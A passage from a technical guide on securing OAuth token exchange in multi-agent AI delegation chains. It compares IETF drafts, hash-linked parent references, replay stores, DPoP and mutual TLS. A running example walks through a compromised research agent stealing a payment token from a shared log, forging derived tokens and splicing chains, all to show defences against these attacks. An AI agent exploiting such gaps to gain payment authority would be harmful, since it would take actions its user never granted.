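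In large services, one agent may run as many copies. In Chhaya's example, a copy that identifies itself as agent-x-instance-47 presents a token addressed to agent-x-service. The two names don't match, so the server needs a list or rule that assigns instances to services. It should not guess from the names, because an attacker who could register an agent called payments-agent-test might then pass for a copy of the payments agent. McGuinness requires configured mapping rules and treats identifiers as different when no rule connects them. However, mapping also lets any compromised copy exchange tokens meant for the others.

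The comparison works only if delegation tokens name agents, and many access tokens name an API instead. If T2's aud were the payments API, the payments agent's legitimate request would fail step 4. A company that wants this check has to address tokens to agents during delegation and to APIs only at the last exchange, as Alice's company does.

When a chain crosses several organisations, each authorization server sets the audience for its own part of the chain. As Chhaya points out, the next server can trust the aud claim it receives but cannot verify that the previous server made the comparison. A server that skips the comparison can therefore undo the check for the servers after it.

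### Capping the expiry time

Suppose the server gives every new token a lifetime of 60 minutes and has no cap. T2 expires at 10:00, but if the payments agent exchanges it at 09:59, the new token works until 10:59. If that token is addressed to the payments agent itself, the agent can exchange it at 10:58 for one that lasts until 11:58. It can repeat this indefinitely, although Alice granted access for only one hour.

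The other steps do not reliably prevent this. The agent exchanges its own token each time, so the `aud` check passes, and the scope never grows. The depth limit may not help either, because McGuinness allows the server to keep the chain unchanged when the new actor is the same as the current one.

With a cap, the server calculates the expiry as follows:

```
new expiry = min(time of exchange + normal lifetime, parent's expiry)
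```

For the exchange at 09:59, this gives min(10:59, 10:00) = 10:00, so the payments agent's token is valid for one minute. Because the server applies the rule at every exchange, no token derived from T0, directly or through other tokens, can expire later than T0.

Kumar makes the cap mandatory. McGuinness sets no cap but recommends that delegated tokens have shorter lifetimes than other tokens and last no longer than the task needs. That advice limits how long an attacker can use one token but doesn't prevent the chain of renewals. The two measures work well together because T4 would have lasted 40 minutes even with the cap, whereas one-minute tokens, as in an example in RFC 8693, would have made the attacker return to the server repeatedly for new ones.

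Legitimate work also stops at 10:00. If the invoices take longer, either Alice has to approve a new grant or the coordinator has to use a refresh token. A refresh token can bypass these checks unless the server repeats them.

### The intermediate consent step

The server can name the next agent in an aud claim only if it knows which agent that will be, and nobody can list every delegate when the task starts. Dissanayaka added that a long may_act list could make tokens very large, and that a fixed list would prevent a system from switching to another trusted agent when one failed.

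Dissanayaka's answer was an intermediate consent step, in which the server approves each delegate when the need arises:

1. The agent that needs help asks the authorization server for a token meant for a particular sub-agent.
2. The server checks a condition, such as whether the sub-agent belongs to a highly trusted group. For riskier access it can ask the user, for example with a notification on their phone.
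3. If the answer is yes, the server issues a token that names the sub-agent in its aud claim, its may_act claim or both. The sub-agent can later exchange this token.

In the running example, nobody has to know about the summariser at 09:00. The research agent finds at 09:10 that it needs one and asks the server, which approves the summariser and issues a token addressed to it.

At 09:20 the attacker, now in control of the research agent, might request a token meant for the payments agent. A check on the sub-agent alone could well approve this, because a company would presumably put its payments agent in the most trusted group. The new token would grant only invoices:read, but it would record a delegation that the coordinator never intended. The server therefore has to check whether the requesting agent may delegate to the sub-agent, as well as whether the sub-agent is trustworthy.

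Chhaya supported the step and listed its drawbacks. Each delegation adds a call to the authorization server, and the agent must wait for the answer. If the server fails, all delegation between agents stops, so it has to be more reliable than a server that only handles logins. Agents with poor connections cannot use the step. Chhaya suggested that the server issue signed receipts to these agents in advance.

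How much these drawbacks matter depends on what the company already does. In Alice's company, the authorization server issues every derived token, so an outage would stop new delegations even without the consent step. The consent step mostly adds an extra exchange, which takes perhaps a fraction of a second each time. The change would affect a company much more if its agents simply pass tokens to one another. Asking the user takes even longer, since Alice may be in a meeting when the notification arrives.

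Some of those questions could come earlier. Kumar requires the original consent screen to show any important limits on delegation. At 09:00, Alice could then approve the use of summarisers, and the server would need to contact her only for anything outside that approval.

Chhaya also expected the step to work with existing clients, because only the server's rules change. The message format does stay the same, but the server would refuse requests from a client that now obtains a token for its delegate in one exchange, as the research agent did with T3, until somebody rewrote the client to use two exchanges.

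No published version of the on-behalf-of draft includes the consent step, so developers can adopt it as a design but do not yet have a specification to cite. Dissanayaka and Senarath published the latest revision on 25 August 2025, and it expired the day before Dissanayaka described the step to the mailing list. The draft's history showed no newer revision by late July 2026. The latest revision covers the first delegation, from a user to an agent. It adds a requested_actor parameter, which the client uses to name the agent when asking for the user's consent, and an actor token, which authenticates the agent when the client collects the access token. Chhaya thought the revision handled that single delegation well but noted that it covered neither longer chains nor may_act.

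### What RFC 8693 and the newer drafts require

Of the listed checks, RFC 8693 requires only token validation. The drafts by McGuinness and Kumar go further, but neither includes every check.

| Check | RFC 8693 | McGuinness | Kumar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client authentication | server's choice | mandatory if may_act is the basis and there is no actor token | mandatory |
| Valid tokens | mandatory, criteria left open | mandatory, with steps for each type | mandatory for the subject token |
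| Parent and grant still active | left to policy | not among the steps for access tokens | no explicit rule for exchanges |
| aud matches the actor | left to policy | left to policy | left to policy |
| Permission for a new actor | may_act optional | mandatory, by local policy | no explicit rule |
| Scope no wider than the parent's | left to policy | mandatory | mandatory |
| Expiry no later than the parent's | left to policy | short lifetimes recommended | mandatory |
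| Limit on depth | left to policy | mandatory, limit chosen locally | recommended |

RFC 8693 also leaves the record in step 9 to each deployment, and Kumar explicitly leaves storing parent identifiers in the database to the implementation.

McGuinness cites section 4 of RFC 8693 for the rule that a derived token's scope may not exceed its parent's, but that section only defines claims, including the format of the scope claim. A server can therefore follow the RFC and still issue a token with a wider scope than its parent's. McGuinness also recommends that systems spanning several organisations support delegation chains of at least four actors. A server must refuse a request that would exceed its limit and may not drop earlier actors to make the chain fit, since that would falsify the history.

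The Actor Profile also recommends that the resource server check the subject and the current actor as a pair. This helps when an agent presents a token for a user it should not represent. It would not have stopped T4, because that token names Alice and the payments agent, which is a valid pair for the payments API.

Both drafts are individual proposals, not standards. McGuinness published the Actor Profile on 30 April 2026 without adoption by the OAuth Working Group. It was due to expire on 1 November 2026, and no later revision appears to have replaced it. Kumar's draft, from 30 August 2026, remains current until March 2027. Its reference implementation, Grantex, is incomplete, so it offers little evidence yet of how the rules work in practice.

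The IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026), the working group's new charter, includes "Complex Delegation" for automated agents in its work programme, but none of its three milestones covers the checks described here. According to minutes published by the IETF (2026), George Fletcher told a June meeting that a search with Claude had found 32 drafts on agents and delegation from the previous six months, and asked how the group should decide which to take up.

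## Linking a derived token to its parent

In the last step of the checklist, the authorization server records each new token's parent, because the token's other claims don't show which of Alice's jobs it belongs to. Suppose that at 09:05 Alice asks the coordinator to handle another batch of invoices and grants it a new token, U0, with the same two scopes as T0. The coordinator derives U1 from U0 for the same research agent, again with only invoices:read. U1 and T1 differ only in their identifiers and times. When the research agent obtains T3 for the summariser at 09:10, nothing in T3 shows which of the two it came from without a recorded parent. If Alice then cancels the first job, the server cannot determine whether T3 should stop working.

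A parent reference fills this gap by tying a derived token to the exact token it came from. It can take four main forms.

### Four kinds of parent reference

The simplest is a table at the authorization server, with one row for each token's jti:

```
token   parent   requested by
T0      none     coordinator
T1      T0       coordinator
T2      T0       coordinator
T3      T1       research agent
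```

The authorization server traces T3 back to Alice's grant by following two entries, from T3 to T1 and from T1 to T0. The token itself contains no information about its ancestry, so a resource server that needs to identify the parent has to query the authorization server and trust the response.

The server can also copy the parent's jti into the derived token. The invoice service could then see from T3, even offline, that the issuer named T1 as the parent, but it would still have to look up T1 to learn its scope or holder. An honest authorization server never reuses a jti, but a jti is only a name, and in designs where agents sign derived tokens themselves, a dishonest agent could give two different tokens the same one. Copying the jti also reduces privacy slightly. T1 and T2 would both contain T0's jti, so two services that compared their logs could discover that the tokens came from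 the same job.

A cryptographic hash of the parent removes the ambiguity. The hash is a short value computed from the token's bytes, and nobody can feasibly construct a different token with the same value. If T3 contains the hash of T1, a verifier that has both tokens can confirm the match offline. To check the whole chain, it also needs T0, so the sender has to pass on every ancestor. The invoice service would then see that the coordinator can create payments, which is information it doesn't need. Niyikiza (2026) warns in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* that such a chain can reveal who delegates to whom, the context of the task and the limits on each tool, because the tokens are signed but not encrypted.

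The remaining form is a signed receipt for each delegation. In the design that McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance*, proposes, the issuer that adds an actor signs a receipt for that step, and the token carries the receipts, newest first. The newest receipt in T3 would include these claims:

```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example.com",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": { "sub": "summariser", "iss": "https://auth.example.com" },
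  "origin_jti": "T3",
  "prh": "(hash of the research agent's receipt)"
}
```

The prh claim links each receipt to the next older one through a hash of that older receipt, not of the parent token. The older receipts contain the identifiers of T1 and T0 in their origin_jti claims, but McGuinness treats these as information only. Receipts do not record the scope, audience or lifetime of the earlier tokens, so a verifier cannot use them to check attenuation.

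| Parent reference | What a verifier can prove | Network | What it reveals about earlier parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| jti in a server table | which parent the server recorded | needed by everyone except the server | nothing in the token |
| jti in the derived token | which parent the issuer named | needed only to look up the parent | an identifier shared by tokens with the same parent |
| hash of the parent | which exact token is the parent and, with the full chain, that authority never grew | not needed | every claim in every earlier token |
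| signed receipts | that trusted issuers recorded each actor | needed only to fetch the issuers' keys | the actors, and the user identifier at each step |

For Alice's company the table is enough, because one authorization server issues every token and can look up any parent itself. Similarly, *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) argues that hashes are redundant where a server takes part in every delegation, because they let a verifier with no network access reconstruct information the server would already have. The paper presents this offline method and the server-based protocol in the IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) as two halves of one design. McGuinness likewise says that receipts add overhead for little benefit when only one issuer is trusted. The table is no longer enough if the invoice service belongs to a supplier that cannot reach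 the company's authorization server, or would rather not depend on it.

### The hash-linked chain

Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, gives a formal definition of a hash-linked chain, as part of a framework for AI agents in US federal agencies. Each delegation token is a tuple:

```
τ = (id, src, dst, σ, ι, π, h_p, t_exp, sig)
```

Here src is the party that delegates, dst is the recipient, σ is the set of permitted actions, h_p is the parent hash, t_exp is the expiry time and sig is the signature. The id field identifies the token. The remaining two fields, ι and π, hold the user's intent and the policies that apply, and play no part in linking. A delegation chain is a sequence [τ_0, τ_1, ..., τ_n] that meets three conditions:

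```
(i)    τ_0.src is a human user
(ii)   τ_i.dst = τ_{i+1}.src     for every consecutive pair
(iii)  τ_i.h_p = H(τ_{i-1})      for all i > 0
```

Condition (ii), continuity, requires the recipient of authority in one step to be the delegator in the next. T0, T1 and T3 satisfy it because Alice delegates to the coordinator, the coordinator to the research agent, and the research agent to the summariser. Condition (iii) makes tampering detectable. Changing one character of T0 changes its hash, which then no longer matches the value in T1. Updating T1 to match changes T1's hash, which then no longer matches the value in T3. To hide the change, a forger would have to rewrite and re-sign every later token.

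Attenuation is a separate property in Patil's model, written σ_{i+1} ⊆ σ_i. A central service checks it before signing each token, and agents cannot sign tokens themselves. The same service stores all tokens in a server table keyed by hash, so it can trace any action back to the user with one lookup per delegation. Patil notes that the properties hold only if the service enforces them correctly.

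### Checking a chain without the authorization server

Asor's draft, which calls its format the Agent Delegation Chain, puts the parent hash in a claim named par_hash. This is the SHA-256 hash of the parent's encoded header and payload, joined by a dot. It excludes the parent's signature, whereas Patil hashes the whole token.

The sender presents the full chain with its request. The resource server then performs eight steps and refuses the request at the first failure:

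1. Verify the signature on every token. The first token must verify under a root key that the resource server already trusts.
2. Compute the hash of each parent and compare it with par_hash in the next token.
3. Check the depth. The first token has a del_depth of 0, each later token is one higher, and the last value must be below the first token's del_max_depth.
4. Confirm that no token has more authority than its parent.
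5. Confirm that every token is within its validity period and that none expires later than its parent.
6. Require the sender to prove possession of the key named in the last token.
7. If a token refers to a status list, which shows revoked tokens, check it against a cached copy of that list.
8. Confirm that the last token permits the requested action.

At 09:12 the summariser asks the invoice service for an invoice and presents T0, T1 and T3. The draft separates the parts of a scope with dots, so invoices:read becomes invoices.read. We assume T0 sets del_max_depth to 5, the draft's example of a suitably low limit.

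| | T0 | T1 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From | Alice | coordinator | research agent |
| To | coordinator | research agent | summariser |
| Scopes | invoices.read, payments.create | invoices.read | invoices.read |
| del_depth | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| par_hash | none | H(T0) | H(T1) |
| Expiry | 10:00 | 10:00 | 10:00 |

All three signatures verify. The invoice service hashes T0 and finds the result in T1, then hashes T1 and finds the result in T3. The depths run from 0 to 2, which is below 5. T1's only scope also appears in T0, and T3's appears in T1. It is not yet 10:00, and no token expires later than its parent. The summariser proves it has the key named in T3, the cached list shows no revocations, and invoices.read covers the request. The service returns the invoice without contacting the authorization server.

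Step 4 covers numerical and other limits as well as scopes. Suppose T0 had capped each payment at 500 euros. T2 would have to repeat or lower that cap. If T2 left it out, the check would fail, because a missing limit means no limit. A resource server must also refuse the request if it finds a type of limit it does not recognise.

### Replacing T1 with another token

Suppose the summariser presents T0, T2 and T3 instead. Much of this chain looks right. T2 contains the hash of T0, its depth is 1 and it expires at 10:00. But the pair T2 and T3 breaks three rules:

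- **Hash:** T3 contains H(T1), which differs from H(T2).
- **Recipient match:** T2 went to the payments agent, but the research agent delegated T3.
- **Scope:** T3 permits invoices.read, which T2 does not.

Asor's algorithm rejects the chain at step 2, and without the hash it would have rejected it at step 4. It does not check whether the recipient matches.

The hash seems unnecessary here only because T2 is so different from T1. If the summariser has copies of U0 and U1, it can present U0, U1 and T3. The agents and scopes match the real chain, the depths are right, and U1 expires at 10:05, after T3 does, so only the hash check fails.

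Niyikiza calls this attack grant-context substitution. The summariser gains no new scope, but its work now appears to belong to Alice's second job. If she has cancelled the first job, a service that checked only T3's supposed ancestors would find U0 and U1 both active. An approval Alice gave for the second job might also seem to cover the summariser's request.

Asor calls this kind of parent swap chain splicing. In the splice Chhaya described, an honest server issues the false token itself and would write a correct parent hash into it. If the research agent pairs T1 with the payments agent's credential, the resulting token contains H(T1), comes from T1's rightful recipient and has no more scope than T1. It passes every check on the link, so the server still needs its rule about who may delegate to whom.

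### Who signed the derived token

Asor's step 1 specifies a key only for the first token. This is a problem if agents sign derived tokens themselves, because each agent also receives copies of the earlier tokens. The compromised research agent has T0 as well as T1, so it could write a new token with the scope payments.create and the hash of T0, name its own key as the holder's key, and sign it.

This forgery passes most of the checks. The hash is correct, the depth is 1, T0 includes payments.create, and the research agent can prove possession of a key it chose. If the payments API accepts a signature from any registered agent, it will make the payment, and the attacker does not need to find T2 in a log.

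Niyikiza's draft closes this gap. Each token's cnf claim specifies its holder's public key, and a derived token's signature must verify under the key in its parent's cnf claim. T0 specifies the coordinator's key, so a token that the research agent derived from T0 fails. The derived token's iss claim must also contain a fingerprint of the same key. This is in effect Patil's continuity condition, with keys instead of names. An implementer of Asor's draft should add the same rule, unless the authorization server signs every token. In that case, step 1 can require the server's key for every token, and the server must match the recipient when it issues the token.

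Neil Madden raised a related objection on the OAuth mailing list in June 2026. Deriving a token leaves its parent tokens valid, and he asked what prevents an agent from replaying one. Macaroons, an older token format, partly prevent this. Adding a restriction to a macaroon replaces its authentication tag, so the recipient cannot recover the broader token.

Niki Niyikiza (2026) replied that parent tokens stay valid by design, because a coordinating agent often creates several narrower tokens while still using its own. A copied parent token is useless without its holder's private key, since every request requires proof of that key. Niyikiza agreed to clarify this in the draft and to add the comparison with macaroons. A drawback of macaroons is that a service needs the original secret to verify one, so any service that can check them can also create them.

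The reply is convincing as long as agents keep their keys secret. An attacker who takes over the coordinator can do everything T0 permits until it expires, and a parent reference would not prevent this.

The two drafts use the same names for several claims, and Asor intends them to converge, but they are not yet interchangeable:

| | Asor | Niyikiza |
|---|---|---|
| Parent hash | SHA-256 of header and payload | the same |
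| Signer of a derived token | not specified | the parent's holder |
| Authority | scopes, with limits | tools, with limits on each argument |
| Proof of possession | tied to the request | tied to the tool and its exact arguments |
| T3 when del_max_depth is 2 | refused | accepted |
| Revocation | cached status list, if the token refers to one | outside the draft |
| User | named in the sub claim | no sub claim |

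The difference in depth arises because Asor's draft requires T3's del_depth, which is 2, to be less than the maximum, while Niyikiza's draft also allows it to equal the maximum. A company that mixed software for the two drafts could see valid requests fail for no obvious reason.

The missing sub claim matters more, because without it the payments API could verify the whole chain but not that the payment was for Alice, unless the company added its own claim. Niyikiza omits sub because any delegating party could write whatever it liked there, and identifies holders by their keys instead. Niyikiza's authorization server issues only the first token and does not have to track the rest. This saves a network call at each delegation, but the server has no list of derived tokens when it needs to revoke them.

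### What a correct link does not prove

A correct hash proves that whoever created T3 had T1's exact contents, but not that T1 is still active, because revoking T1 does not change its bytes. The resource server has to check T1's status separately, and a cached status list may lag behind a revocation. Asor requires each deployment to document this delay and suggests shorter token lifetimes to limit its effect.

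The link also does not identify who is presenting the token. If an attacker copies T0, T1 and T3 from a log, every hash in the copy is correct. Only the proof of possession in step 6 distinguishes the summariser from the attacker. The hashes stay the same each time the token is used, so detecting repeated use requires a record of earlier requests.

A parent hash would not have stopped the theft of payment authority at 09:20 either. The authorization server mistakenly accepted T2 from the wrong agent and derived T4 from it, so it would have put the correct hash of T2 into T4. The hash would still have been useful afterwards, because a company that knew T2 had leaked could have searched for tokens derived from T2 and found T4.

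### How much history to disclose

Some designs record the history of a delegation without referring to the parent token. The delegation_chain claim, which Liu and colleagues propose, contains one record for each delegation between agents. Each record names the delegator and the recipient, gives the time and includes the authorization server's signature, but contains neither a parent's jti nor a parent hash. Their draft recommends that the delegating agent sign the record too, so that a compromised server cannot invent a delegation and the agent cannot later deny one.

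The signature on the whole token prevents an agent from removing or reordering records. A record can also include a reference to the user's original consent, which could distinguish Alice's two jobs but not two tokens from the same job, such as two that the coordinator issued to the research agent with different limits.

The draft's continuity rule appears to contain a mistake. Records run from newest to oldest, but the rule requires each older record's delegator to equal the next newer record's recipient. For T3, the newer record is "research agent to summariser" and the older one is "coordinator to research agent", so the rule compares the coordinator with the summariser and fails. The draft's example with two delegations fails in the same way. The surrounding text makes clear that the rule should instead require the older record's recipient to equal the newer record's delegator.

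The resource server must also confirm that scope never grew along the chain, but the scope field in each record is optional. If the records omit it, the invoice service receives only T3's final scope and must rely on the authorization server for the rest of the check.

A delegation_chain claim reveals every agent involved and when each delegation took place, and may include policies and a summary of the task. Liu and colleagues estimate that each record takes 500 to 1,000 bytes, so five delegations could add 5 KB to a token, while many web proxies limit request headers to 8 KB. Their alternative is to keep the chain at the authorization server and put only a reference in the token. This shrinks the token, but the resource server again needs the network to retrieve the chain.

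Prasad and colleagues' draft defines six profiles, combining three levels of disclosure with two kinds of evidence, so that a deployment can choose how much to disclose. In the "declared" profiles, recipients rely on the authorization server's assertion that the chain is continuous. In the "verified" profiles, each actor also signs a proof of its step, and the token carries a cumulative commitment, a value that ties each step to the accepted state before it.

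An actor joins the chain in these profiles only when it acts towards another party, not when it receives a token. By the time the summariser calls the invoice service, the full chain is coordinator, research agent, summariser. What the invoice service sees depends on the design:

| Design | Agents visible to the invoice service |
|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | all three, with the time of each delegation |
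| Prasad and colleagues, full disclosure | all three |
| Prasad and colleagues, subset disclosure | those that the authorization server selects, possibly none |
| Prasad and colleagues, actor-only disclosure | the summariser |
| McGuinness | all three, if the receipts are complete |

Actor-only disclosure protects the most information, but a service cannot use it to enforce a rule about earlier actors. The company also has to choose a profile before the workflow begins, because it cannot change the profile partway through. Even the most private profile includes a workflow identifier that stays the same throughout, so the invoice service and the payments API could connect the two halves of Alice's job by comparing their logs. The identifier does not show which token is the parent, because tokens derived from T1 and T2 would share it.

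The designs also differ in who vouches for the history when a chain crosses company boundaries. Under Liu and colleagues' draft, the receiving company's authorization server can re-sign the earlier records, so the company's partners have to trust that server. Prasad and colleagues put the commitment in the token but, as McGuinness points out, leave the underlying evidence at the authorization server, where an auditor has to request it. Receipts keep each original issuer's signature, so a server later in the chain cannot fabricate earlier steps.

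If only some servers support receipts, the oldest steps go missing first, including the user's original delegation, which is often the one an auditor most wants. An attacker who controls one issuer can also create receipts for any of that issuer's users and attach them to another user's chain if the user's identifier changes between companies. A receipt proves what an issuer recorded but doesn't prove that the agent agreed to it, so a companion draft published by the IETF has each actor sign for its own step.

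### Status of the drafts

All of these proposals for OAuth are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF and which expire after six months unless the author renews them. They are individual submissions that no working group has adopted. SentinelAgent is a research framework, not a proposed standard. On 5 December 2026 the latest versions were:

| Draft | Version | Published | Expires |
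|---|---|---|---|
| Asor, Agent Delegation Chain | 01 | September 2026 | 7 March 2027 |
| Niyikiza, Attenuating Authorization Tokens | 01 | 15 June 2026 | 17 December 2026 |
| McGuinness, Actor Receipts | 00 | July 2026 | 5 January 2027 |
| Liu and colleagues, delegation_chain claim | 00 | June 2026 | 8 December 2026 |
| Prasad and colleagues, actor-chain profiles | 01 | 15 June 2026 | 17 December 2026 |

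Three of the five will expire within two weeks of that date unless new versions appear. Others are competing for the same role. For example, *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) puts a chain of delegation links in a web request header and requires the verifier to check every link.

No adopted standard yet requires an exchanged token to reference its parent. A company that wants this link has to build it, and a server table is the safest choice because it needs no new claims and no changes to the services that receive the tokens. A custom claim such as par_hash provides no protection until those services check it.

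## Detecting reuse with unique identifiers and key binding

The server cannot tell from a parent reference that an attacker has copied T2 and used it again, so it needs another check. It can record which tokens it has already accepted, or require whoever presents a token to prove they hold a particular cryptographic key.

### The jti claim and the replay store

The authorization server sets each token's jti claim when it issues the token. The claim is optional in the JWT standard, but Jones and colleagues require its values to be very unlikely to repeat by accident, even across several issuers. They say the claim "can be used to prevent the JWT from being replayed", but do not explain how.

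Bertocci's profile requires the jti claim but doesn't include it in the resource server's checks, so a payments API can follow the profile exactly and still accept the same jti repeatedly. The identifier prevents reuse only if a server records the values it has accepted and rejects repeats.

A replay store is a record of the identifiers a server has seen. For a token that should work only once, the server proceeds as follows:

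1. Validate the token and run all other checks on the request.
2. Insert the token's issuer and jti into the store, in a single atomic operation that fails if the entry already exists.
3. Continue if the insert succeeds, and refuse the request if it fails.
4. Delete the entry once the token is too old to pass the expiry check.

The insert has to be atomic because two copies of T2 might arrive within milliseconds of each other. If the server checked for an entry and then wrote one in a separate operation, it could check both requests before recording either, and accept both.

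The server should also compare the aud claim with the client before it inserts T2's jti. Otherwise, the research agent could present T2, be refused and still use up the token, so the payments agent's own request would fail. The insert therefore belongs in step 9 of the nine-step checklist, in the same transaction as the record of the new token.

A server can delete a token's entry too early because the JWT standard lets servers accept a token for a few minutes after its expiry time, to allow for differences between clocks. If a server accepts T2 until 10:02 but deletes T2's entry at 10:00, a thief can reuse the token during those two minutes.

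The store's size depends on the rate of new entries and how long each one stays:

```
200 tokens per second × 600 seconds = 120,000 live entries
```

With tokens that last 10 minutes, the store would hold 120,000 entries and take up about 12 MB at 100 bytes per entry. Two minutes of leeway would raise the total to 144,000 entries. One-hour tokens like Alice's, without the leeway, would raise it to 720,000, which is still small for a modern database.

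Sharing the store between servers is usually harder than finding room for it. Fett, Campbell and colleagues warn in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* that strict single-use checks may not be feasible when several servers behind one address share no state. If Alice's company ran four authorization servers with separate stores, an attacker could exchange T2 once at each. A shared store solves this, but if it fails, the servers must either refuse exchanges or accept them without checking for reuse. For payments, refusing seems better.

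### When the thief acts first

A replay store detects only the second use of a token. If the attacker exchanges T2 at 09:20, there is no alarm until the server refuses the payments agent at 09:30, and T4 keeps working even then. If there had been no invoices to pay that morning, the payments agent might never have presented T2, and nobody would have noticed the attack.

*Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty with refresh tokens, which a client trades for new access tokens. Under rotation, the server replaces the refresh token at every use and invalidates the old one. If a thief and the real client both use a copy, one of them will present an invalid token. The server cannot tell which of them did, so it revokes the active refresh token, and the client has to obtain a new grant. A second exchange of T2 likewise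 makes the first one suspect and requires a decision about what to revoke.

Rotation is meant for public clients, which have no credentials of their own. A server that authenticates its clients can record which client made each exchange, but this record is of limited help. The aud check already stops the research agent from exchanging T2 in its own name. The remaining risk is an attacker who also has the payments agent's credentials, because the log would then show the payments agent for both exchanges.

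### Distinguishing replay from normal use

Most access tokens are meant to be used repeatedly. If the summariser has forty invoices to read, it presents the same token to the invoice service forty times, and a one-use rule there would block every request after the first. Recording whole tokens to detect reuse makes more sense at the authorization server, where agents exchange them for new ones.

Even there, a token can be presented more than once for legitimate reasons. The coordinator exchanges T0 twice, for T1 and T2, and may send both requests at once. If the payments agent loses its connection after the server issues a token but before the response arrives, it tries again, and the second request looks much like a replay.

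The strictest rule allows each token to be exchanged only once. Jones's early draft of the token exchange standard mentioned a one-time-use restriction as a possible limit on impersonation. The rule suits T2, because the payments agent needs to exchange it for only one payments API token, which it can use for every invoice until 10:00. It does not suit T0, because the coordinator could exchange T0 for T1 but could not exchange it again for T2.

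For T0, the server could set a quota of two children. It would have to check and increase the count atomically, as with the store. An attacker can use any slack in the quota. If the company sets the quota at five to allow for failures and the coordinator uses two, a thief can make three exchanges before the server refuses one. A quota per parent also does little to limit the whole token family. With five children per parent and three generations, one grant can produce 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 derived tokens.

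An idempotency key lets a client retry an exchange without being issued an additional token. The client chooses a random value for each exchange and sends the same value with any retry. The server stores the value with its response and answers retries with that same response, including the original token. RFC 8693 defines no parameter for this, so a company would have to add its own.

The server should return a stored response only if the request comes from the same authenticated client and has the same subject token, audience and scope. Otherwise, an attacker who copied the payments agent's whole request from a log could resend it and receive the agent's new token. An idempotency key doesn't prevent replay by itself, because an attacker can choose a new one.

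| Rule | Thief exchanges T2 first | Coordinator needs T1 and T2 from T0 | Client retries after a lost response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exchange per token | thief succeeds, payments agent fails | second exchange fails | retry fails |
| Quota of children | both succeed if the quota has room | both succeed with a quota of two | retry uses up part of the quota |
| Idempotency key alone | both succeed | both succeed | client receives the original token |

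Alice's company could reasonably allow one exchange for T2 and two for T0, with idempotency keys for both. These rules limit how many tokens are issued, but the token from a single exchange can still create any number of payments until it expires. The payments API therefore needs its own protection against paying an invoice twice.

### Binding a token to a key with DPoP

A copy of a sender-constrained token is useless without the right key, so the server does not have to guess whether a repeated request is innocent. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend such tokens for both authorization servers and resource servers. They note that an attacker who can only read a server's logs may be unable to replay a sender-constrained token even at that server. T2 leaked through much the same kind of access.

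Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) requires a signature with every request. The client has a public and a private key, and the token's cnf ("confirmation") claim contains a hash of the public one. With each request, the client sends a proof, which is a small JWT signed with the private key. If the server binds T2 to the payments agent's key, the relevant claims are:

```
T2:     "aud": "payments-agent"
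        "cnf": { "jkt": "(hash of the payments agent's public key)" }

proof:  "jti": "(random value, new for each proof)"
        "htm": "POST"
        "htu": "https://auth.example.com/token"
        "iat": (time of signing)
        "ath": "(hash of T2)"
```

The htm and htu claims give the request's method and address, and ath identifies the token. The proof's header contains the public key. The server verifies the signature, compares the method and address with the actual request, checks that the proof is recent, and compares the hash of the public key with the hash in T2.

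The attacker has T2 but cannot sign with the payments agent's key. A proof signed with the research agent's key has a valid signature, but the key does not match the hash in T2. If the attacker copies one of the payments agent's proofs, the key matches, but the proof works only at the same address and for a short time, preferably seconds or minutes. The server can also refuse the copied proof if it has stored the proof's jti.

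This last check uses a replay store for proofs instead of tokens. The summariser can now present one token forty times with forty different proofs, so normal use no longer resembles replay. At 200 requests a second, with proofs valid for one minute, the store holds 12,000 proof identifiers. Because clients choose these identifiers, Fett and colleagues advise servers to reject unnecessarily long ones or store only a hash, so that an attacker cannot exhaust the server's memory. They also recommend a new proof for every retry, since the server may refuse the old one. A retried exchange still needs an idempotency key, because the server cannot tell from a new proof that the request is a repeat.

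### Extra rules for token exchange

The DPoP standard alone does not protect T2 at the authorization server. It requires the key comparison at resource servers and when a public client presents a refresh token, but not when a client presents a subject token. In an ordinary token request, the proof determines only which key the server binds the new token to, so the attacker could still obtain T4, bound to the research agent's key.

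The company therefore has to add a check that the proof's key matches T2's cnf claim. It should also require ath in exchange requests, since the standard requires it only at resource servers. A proof does not cover the request body, which contains T2, the audience and the scope. Without ath, someone who intercepted an unused proof could combine it with another token bound to the same key.

The server also has to bind T2 to the right key. The coordinator requests T2, so a normal DPoP request would bind the token to the coordinator's key, and the payments agent could not use it. The server can instead bind T2 to the public key in the payments agent's registration.

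Some software avoids this step by reusing the parent's key. Shark's *OAuthClient.token_exchange()* function obtains narrower tokens for other agents, but the parent and child tokens share one key pair. The agent that receives the child token needs the private key to use it, and could use the same key with any copy of the parent token it found.

Agents cannot pass proofs along a chain either, so each agent has to sign its own. Ena points out in a profile for token exchange that one API cannot forward a DPoP header to the next, because the header works only once and only for the original address.

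In Alice's company, key binding adds the most protection at the end of the chain, where the aud check no longer helps. The token that the payments agent receives at 09:30 names the payments API as its audience, so if it were a bearer token and leaked into the shared log, the research agent could use it. With DPoP, the API would also require a proof signed with the payments agent's key.

Key binding protects a token only if the API enforces it. A service that supports only bearer tokens will probably ignore the cnf claim and accept a bound token without any proof. An authorization server may also answer a DPoP request with an ordinary bearer token, which a client that needs the protection must discard. *Confirmation Response Parameter for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes that the server include the binding in its response, so that a client can check it even if it cannot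 read the token.

### Mutual TLS

TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, normally requires only the server to prove its identity. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and proves during the handshake that it has the matching private key. Campbell, Bradley and colleagues use mutual TLS to bind access tokens to the client's certificate in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*. The authorization server puts a hash of the certificate in the token's cnf claim, and the resource server compares it with the hash of the certificate used for the connection. If they differ, the resource server must refuse the request.

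A stolen T2 fails as it does with DPoP, if the authorization server also makes this comparison for subject tokens. The research agent can open a connection with its own certificate, but the hash will not match. It could present a copy of the payments agent's certificate, which is not secret, but it could not complete the handshake without the private key.

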